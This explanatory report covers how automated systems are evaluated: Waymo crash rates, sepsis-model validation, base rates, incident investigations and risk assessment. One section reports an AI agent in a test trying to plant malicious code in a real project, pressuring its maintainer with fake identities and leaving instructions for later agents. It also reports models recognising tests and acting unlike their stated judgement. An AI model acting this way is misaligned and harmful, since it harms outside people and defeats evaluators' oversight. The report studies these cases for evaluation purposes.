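Both comparisons leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the institute's areas happened. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and says it has too few miles there for a comparison. The 82% reduction on city streets may not apply at freeway speeds.

#### Empty cars

A crash can injure fewer people when the car is empty. In the institute's data, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, and 25 of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with occupied cars. Empty cars do not explain the whole reduction, because crashes with airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, also fell by 82%.

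*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If the share is half everywhere, Waymo has about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is 64% below the rate for people who drive themselves, compared with 82% below when all of Waymo's miles are counted. The adjustment would be smaller in a comparison with human taxi drivers, because they also drive empty between fares.

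#### Other companies

Waymo's results don't apply to other robotaxis. According to Reyes, Waymo had 1,200 of the 1,434 automated-driving crashes in the federal file from June 2025 to July 2026, but nobody can tell whether that is high or low without every company's mileage. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* tries to estimate crash rates for Tesla and Zoox but acknowledges "a dizzying number of assumptions".

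Researchers can learn something without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies with the mix for human drivers. If intersection crashes fall more than crashes overall, they make up a smaller share of the total. But a company could also lower that share by having more crashes of other kinds. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving.

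### What a crash rate leaves out

Crash rates leave out rule violations that don't cause a collision. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Neither incident caused an injury or a collision, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its cities, as Sataua reports. Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses without a reported collision, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

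Such violations can matter even when traffic is light. If a car has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting a worker each time it enters a closure, it has an 82% chance of entering 100 closures without hitting one. Regulators therefore need to count violations as well as collisions. California has begun to make this easier. Its new rules call for broader data reporting, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, and police can now cite driverless cars, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026).

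A low crash rate does not show that driverless taxis complete their trips. A taxi that stops in any uncertain situation may avoid a collision but leave its passenger a mile from their destination. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard, but that figure excludes rides it failed to complete. To judge Waymo as a taxi service, an evaluator would also need to know how many of the requested trips it completed, how long people waited, where it dropped them off and how often remote staff had to help.

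## Checking decision systems on new data

Mistakes by software that scores, flags or ranks people are harder to notice than a driverless taxi's collision. If hospital software misses an infection, a doctor may find it hours later, and nobody records that an earlier warning was possible. Evaluators therefore have to search for the errors. The standard method is external validation, measuring a system's performance on data from places or times that its developers did not use.

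### How to run an external validation

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software comes from Epic, which makes hospital record systems, and it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Their test at nine US hospitals illustrates the main steps:

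1. Fix the version and the alarm threshold. The team left the software unchanged throughout the study. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results would inflate them, as tuning on a benchmark's final tasks does.
2. Take new cases. The team had trained the software on visits from early 2023, so they tested it on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024. Visits to an unfamiliar hospital would have been a harder test.
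3. Define the true outcome without using the system's output. The team identified sepsis from patients' medical records, and hid the scores from staff so that they could not affect anyone's care.
4. Compute the sensitivity (the share of true cases that the system flags), the false alarms and the calibration.

Calibration is the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. A system can rank people perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it predicts twice each person's real risk, the order stays the same, but a court that detains everyone with a predicted risk above 20% will detain people whose real risk is just over 10%. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about detention before trial. Developers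 built the tool on 1.5 million US cases. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its risk thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a city uses software to find fraudulent benefit claims, as Amsterdam tried to do in a pilot. Of 10,000 claims, 200 (2%) are fraudulent. The software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and clears 90% of the honest ones:

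| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Cleared | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 claims the software flags, or 16%, are fraudulent, so 980 honest people face an investigation. A seller could still truthfully advertise 90% accuracy because the software is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 claims, but a program that cleared every claim would be 98% accurate.

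This 16% is the software's precision, which medical researchers call the positive predictive value. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* is the share of honest claims that the software clears, and *p* is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, the precision equals *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). With equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, the same software would have a precision of 90%. A test set with far more fraud than the city sees would therefore make the software look much more precise than it would be in use.

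A value of 16% may be fine if an official spends two minutes rereading the form, but not if the city stops the family's payments.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays.

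One of their measures was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| AUC at Michigan | 0.63 |
| Stays with an alarm | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,709 (67%) |
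| Alarms that were correct | 12% |

Picking 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did less than twice as well as chance. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and they were often already treating that patient. Only 183 of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

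According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way can score well by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) therefore recommends that hospitals check whether the conditions behind a model's accuracy still hold when staff most need the model.

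Michigan is only one health system, but researchers elsewhere also found that the first version performed poorly. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Conditions can also change within one hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alarms in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many alarms.

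### The revised model

The 2021 results do not describe Epic's current product. The company released a redesigned model in 2022 and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals can also retrain the new model on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

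Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits. To compare four health systems fairly, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
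| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. In the cases it caught, it also gave useful warning, typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But most of its alarms were still false. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower share of correct alarms than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The sites' thresholds also differed so much that Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases if it had used Emory's.

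The 60% sensitivity at Michigan leaves out some patients with sepsis. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no count. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 42%.

Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on the Sepsis-3 definition and measured an AUC of 0.89 with it, 0.94 with a definition for hospital quality reports, and 0.85 with one for public health surveillance. Despite the higher AUC, only 7% of alarms were correct under the hospital quality definition, compared with 11% under Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients met the hospital quality definition.

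Evaluators also have to decide whether to count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did both for 31,951 hospital stays, using a version of the model that had not been retrained locally. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alarms for every correct one. Checking every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alarms for every correct one. The results differed partly because patients without sepsis typically went home within hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. Counting by patient suits a hospital that wants a list of people to watch, while the hourly count is closer to what a nurse faces at each alarm.

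### Evidence for authorised medical devices

Researchers have tested Epic's model unusually often. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials that mainly measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Most devices reach the market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device, which doesn't require a new trial in patients. The review relied on FDA documents and automated literature searches, so it may have missed some studies, and makers may hold unpublished results.

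Devices without a reported clinical study do seem to have more recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

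Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but the lack of a study may not be the cause. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around each estimate was much larger than the difference between them.

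Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a stronger link between missing validation and recalls among 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Of all recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. The analysis adjusted for company type, year and medical specialty, but not for whether a device included hardware. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

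Recalls are a rough guide to effectiveness, because a maker may recall a useful device over a physical hazard and may keep selling a harmless but ineffective one for years.

### Predicting the wrong thing

External validation can show that a system predicts an outcome accurately, but that outcome may be a poor stand-in for the system's purpose. Wang and colleagues examined what they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts a person's future and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. Their examples include:

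| System | Purpose | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, for US courts | Judge the risk of releasing a defendant | Re-arrest or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Find children at risk of maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals |
| ImpactPro, for health programmes | Find patients with the greatest medical need | Healthcare costs |

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives near a clinic and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can rarely get to a doctor and costs $3,000. A system that gives extra care to the patients with the highest predicted costs would choose the first patient, and if it predicted costs perfectly, validation against next year's costs would show no error.

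Even a good stand-in may not identify the people a decision would help. In one of the paper's examples, a student is likely to leave college because they plan to move to another city. The prediction is correct, but extra tutoring won't change the outcome.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, only needs to know whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem this simple, because the effect of the decision always mattered too. They examined eight systems for seven flaws and reported at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that developers should have to justify such systems before anyone uses them.

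That is a reasonable demand when a system can put someone in jail. However, more than half of the 56 findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which the paper attributes partly to companies' secrecy. The findings also do not show that people would decide better without the software, since human judgement can also be biased and inconsistent.

Developers can look for a better target. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose questions about the task and the data for organisations to answer before they build anything. But answering these questions cannot reveal unreported crimes, so a court tool may still have to rely on arrests. Wang and colleagues also suggest testing the effects of decisions directly, though a lender might wait years to learn who repays. They also propose a partial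 lottery, which chooses at random among people who meet a minimum standard. This could work for college places, but they doubt that it suits bail. Simple eligibility categories are easier to understand, but well-organised groups may lobby to be included.

### Acting on a prediction changes the result

Suppose software flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would become seriously ill without extra care. Nurses respond to every alarm and prevent 30 of those illnesses. The records show that only 20 of the 100 became ill, so the share of correct alarms seems to have fallen from 50% to 20%, even though the software worked as intended. If engineers retrain it on these records, it may stop flagging the patients who benefited most. Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated people with asthma as less likely to return to hospital, because hospitals had often sent them to intensive care, where they received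 better treatment.

Acting on alarms can also make software look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alarm prompts them to do both, the patient may count as a sepsis case because of the alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this may have inflated their results for the revised Epic model. They think a large effect is unlikely, because recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly and the hospitals had already been using alarms from the old version.

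Running software silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids both errors, but only until staff start using the scores. Wong and colleagues could not test both Epic versions silently because the hospitals relied on them for care.

A hospital can instead keep a hold-out set, a group of patients whose scores staff never see. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data on patients treated without it. But if the model works, these patients miss its benefits. A smaller group limits this harm but provides less evidence. Among 1,000 patients with a sepsis rate of 3%, there would be 30 cases, and an estimated sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

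Statisticians can also estimate each patient's risk with and without treatment. They usually fix the treatment's effect at a value from causal research, which makes the predictions less accurate, according to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026). The paper proposes an ordinary model for a patient's first assessment and a second model for later changes in treatment. Hospitals would still need records of the treatments that followed each prediction, and the paper on hold-out sets says that collecting these is often impractical, particularly in the UK.

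Even an accurate prediction may not help patients. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that the same model and threshold can lead to different outcomes depending on how clinicians respond, and that records may not show whether they used the model. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alarms from Epic's model. They caution that greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die and staff then diagnose an additional 50 milder cases, all of whom survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% even if the alarms save no one. Comparing deaths among all admitted patients, preferably in a randomised trial, would avoid this error.

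## Incident reports and investigations

Incident investigators work out how a single failure happened, whereas external validation counts a system's errors over thousands of cases and seldom explains any one of them.

### What one failure can establish

Suppose the hospital's lift sensor misses a woman in a wheelchair, and the robot drives in. The accident proves that such a failure is possible. Engineers study the recording and find that she was sitting below the sensor's beam, which explains the failure. They also learn that the safety case was wrong to assume the sensor detects every passenger.

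Investigators still don't know how often the sensor misses people. The rate could be one passenger in 200 or one in 200,000. To estimate it, they would need to know how many passengers the sensor detected, but an accident report covers only the one it missed.

A single failure can count against a claim that failures are very rare. If the maker claims fewer than 1 miss in 10,000, and the lift is occupied at 100 of the robot's checks each week, the chance of a miss in the first week should be below 1%. A miss that week is a good reason to doubt the claim. But if 300 hospitals use the sensor, they make 30,000 such checks a week, and as many as three misses in that time would be consistent with the claim.

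### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated for 20 months and published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

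The car's own records allowed investigators to reconstruct its last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second |
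| 0.2 | Began to slow gradually and sounded an alert |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. It also could not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and its design ruled out hard braking just to soften an impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

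This design depended on an attentive operator, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

Investigators also found failures at Uber. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more test cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

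Investigators can test some of these explanations. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the encounter on a closed course with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model. With its factory-fitted automatic braking on, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history and to brake even when braking could only reduce the impact. It also put a second operator back in each car.

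Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. If the trips were independent, one fatal crash in 50,000 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between one in 2 million and one in 9,000. That range is probably too high, because the route attracted attention only after someone died on it. The earlier trips also did not show that the software could handle people crossing between junctions. Operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians, but operators could take control, so the trips tested the car and the operator together.

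### The school bus recall

Investigators can also study failures that caused no collision. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It reasoned that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

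Waymo explained the cause in December, when it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. According to its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have features to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These features did not cause this problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident, so its filing does not support NHTSA's inference about earlier incidents. Waymo also knew of 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, so the problem was not isolated.

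Waymo installed a software fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but its cars continued to pass school buses. Austin's school district recorded 19 incidents during the school year, five of them after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later case with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Even if the November fix had completely removed the fault in the August software, it would not have corrected the assistant's answer.

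In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The repair therefore did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. For example, if 40 incidents happened in the eight weeks before the fix and 60 in the 24 school weeks after it, the weekly number would have halved, from 5 to 2.5, even though most incidents came after the fix. Schools may also have reported more incidents once they knew about the problem.

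To judge whether the software fix worked, NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after it. Outsiders cannot start this calculation because the total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is mildly encouraging, but few school buses run in summer and police do not cite every violation.

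### Replaying an AI agent's actions

Investigators can restart an AI agent from a saved point as often as they like, which is impossible with the people in a fatal crash. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters. In the most serious run, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

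Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate does not predict how often the model would do so in ordinary use, because the task was hard and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left behind instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

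During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. To find out whether this mistake drove its behaviour, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run with different information:

1. They stopped just before the model submitted the malicious code and had it summarise its work so far, as agents on long tasks commonly do.
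2. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator produced all the responses, so nothing reached the internet.
4. They separately asked the model whether an attack was within the scope of the test and would harm a real person.

Missing information cannot explain most of the behaviour, because the new evidence did not stop the attack. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but with 16 edits it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Because the model's answers did not match its actions, evaluators cannot rely on interviewing a model to learn how it will act during a long task.

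The reason Mythos 5 continued is less certain. Many of its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were invalid. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although people who use such assistants keep these files too. Every invalid argument the researchers identified supported the same conclusion, and attacking a simulated maintainer would have been acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but they had little information about that training. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic examined its training and could not identify a single root cause.

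The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was more widespread:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
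| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

These results are rates, which the original incident could not provide, but they apply only to similar scenarios. The two 0% scores also differ in meaning. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if there were fewer of them.

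### When a system recognises a test

A test is good evidence about ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of test runs as tests and breaks no rules in those, but breaks them in 30% of the others. Evaluators would measure a violation rate of 6%, but in real work, with no tests to recognise, the rate would be 30%.

Recognizing a simulation can also make a system look worse than it is. A model may attack a target it correctly identifies as simulated, even though it would not attack a real person. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of the replay study for the same reason.

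Mythos 5 considered that the challenge might be an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked less. The researchers could not tell whether these models behave better than Mythos 5 or are just better at recognising the test.

Evaluators can read a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but the model may not write that down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the challenge was for, it identified the challenge in 45% of its answers as at least partly an alignment test, though the question may have prompted the idea. In separate research on whether models would sabotage safety work, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the study's test scenarios from real use when asked.

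More realistic tests would help, as would checking results against records of real use. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators against dismissing bad behaviour because a model's output described the target as simulated. In July, Mythos 5's output described its target as simulated when the target was a real person.

### What enters the record

AISI chose to publish its account, as did OpenAI with its own cases. Some large AI developers also have a legal duty to tell the authorities, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) sets out for New York and California. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) gives the OpenAI figures:

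| Arrangement | In force | Deadline | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days | Critical safety incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents |
| OpenAI's voluntary publication | By October 2026 | None | Cases it chooses to publish, 19 so far |

Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June, so the public often learned of them months later. A legal deadline gets information to officials sooner, and a report filed within 72 hours can warn others, but it is unlikely to explain much. AISI published its replay study 12 weeks after discovering the incident, and the NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash, so officials will usually need a later report to learn the cause.

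The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It would probably not cover an agent deceiving a software maintainer during an outside institute's test if nobody is injured. A year with no reports under such a rule could still include many failures like this.

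Counts also depend on the unit. AISI counted the July events as one security incident, but also as 10 runs and 19 separate actions. (These 19 actions are unrelated to OpenAI's 19 cases.) All three counts are correct, but a chart that mixed them would be meaningless.

A failure is also reported only if someone notices it. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests, the earliest in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018 because managers checked some of the recordings, and its record would have looked better if they had checked none.

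Suppose a company's agents exceed their instructions 1,000 times in one year, and staff check 1% of the logs and find 10 cases. The next year the agents exceed their instructions 500 times, but staff check 20% of the logs and find 100 cases. Reports rise tenfold even though the agents failed half as often.

Incentives affect how hard a company searches for incidents. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which discourages it from hiding a known incident but may also discourage it from searching for unknown ones. When publication is voluntary, the company that searches most carefully may get the worst headlines. Regulators could reduce this problem by also requiring companies to report how many agent runs they had, how many they checked and what they counted as an incident. Without that information, readers cannot tell from OpenAI's 19 cases whether its agents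 misbehave more often than those of a company that has published none.

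## Risk and impact assessments before deployment

Before a system goes into use, its developers and buyers can try to foresee failures and other effects. In a risk assessment, they work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how severe it would be. In an impact assessment, they document how the system may benefit or harm individuals, groups and society, and consider whether the benefits justify the harms.

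For a robot that delivers medicines in a hospital, a risk assessment would cover the chance that a patient takes someone else's pills from it. An impact assessment would also cover the effects of the robot working perfectly, such as porters losing shifts and nurses sorting medicines between other jobs. Both assessments affect what the hospital measures later, though neither measures how well the robot performs. If nobody lists the nurses' extra work as a possible effect, the hospital will probably time the deliveries in a trial but not measure that work.

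### A hazard analysis for the hospital robot

The hospital's engineers could analyse the risk from the robot's drawers like this:

1. **Hazard:** A patient takes someone else's medicine from the robot.
2. **Cause:** A nurse in a hurry doesn't push a drawer fully shut, the lock doesn't catch, and the robot drives off through the ward.
3. **Score:** Staff expect this to happen about once a week, and expect a patient to take something on 1 in 50 of those occasions, or about once a year. The wrong medicine could kill, so the severity is the highest possible.
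4. **Safeguard:** The engineers fit a switch that keeps the robot still until every drawer has locked.
5. **Remaining risk:** The switch works in all of 300 trials. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, so a patient might take the wrong medicine about once in a hundred years.

The figures in step 3 are guesses, so the hospital should count unlocked drawers during the robot's first month. If there are five a week, the risk is five times as high. The engineers also have to repeat the analysis with the switch in place, because a safeguard can create new hazards. If the switch often sticks and strands the robot, a busy nurse may tape it down.

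### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Many organisations rank severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ranks. Suppose the hospital uses these scales:

| Rank | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuisance | Once in ten years or less |
| 2 | Minor injury | Once a year |
| 3 | Injury that needs treatment | Once a month |
| 4 | Permanent injury | Once a week |
| 5 | Death | Every day |

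Multiplying severity by likelihood can give very different hazards the same score. A death once in ten years scores 5 × 1, or 5, and so does a box of vitamins that arrives late every day, at 1 × 5. The scores can also put hazards in the wrong order. A bruise once a month scores 2 × 3, or 6, so a hospital using these scores would put preventing 120 bruises in ten years ahead of preventing one death.

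This happens because ranks show only the order of the outcomes. Death is one rank above permanent injury, and a minor injury is one rank above a nuisance, but the gaps are not equal. If the hospital numbered its severities 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100, their order would stay the same, but the rare death would score 100 while the monthly bruise would still score 6.

It is safer to keep the two quantities separate and to estimate actual frequencies where possible. The hospital could list the expected deaths, injuries and nuisances over ten years, and require a senior doctor to approve any risk of death, however small. Someone still has to decide how many bruises matter as much as one death, but others can see that decision and challenge it.

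### ISO/IEC 42005

*AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, May 2025) gives guidance to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Its template covers the system's purpose, intended and unintended uses, data and algorithms, where it will operate, and the people it may affect. The organisation then records benefits and harms, possible failures and misuse, and what it will do about them. Because the organisation sets its own thresholds for sensitive uses, it can follow the standard and still approve a poor system.

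Organisations should assess a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring in service. The standard's final draft lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including new users, new data, different performance and a different operating environment. The organisation should reassess before making such a change. For example, before sending its robot to the children's ward, the hospital should consider what children might do with it.

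The child and the taped-down drawer switch are both examples of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the draft defines as use that the developer did not intend but that results from "readily predictable behaviour". A maker that dismisses either as the user's fault leaves a known cause of accidents out of its analysis.

Organisations can use a shorter assessment to identify high-risk systems instead of fully assessing every system, as long as they document what they count as high-risk.

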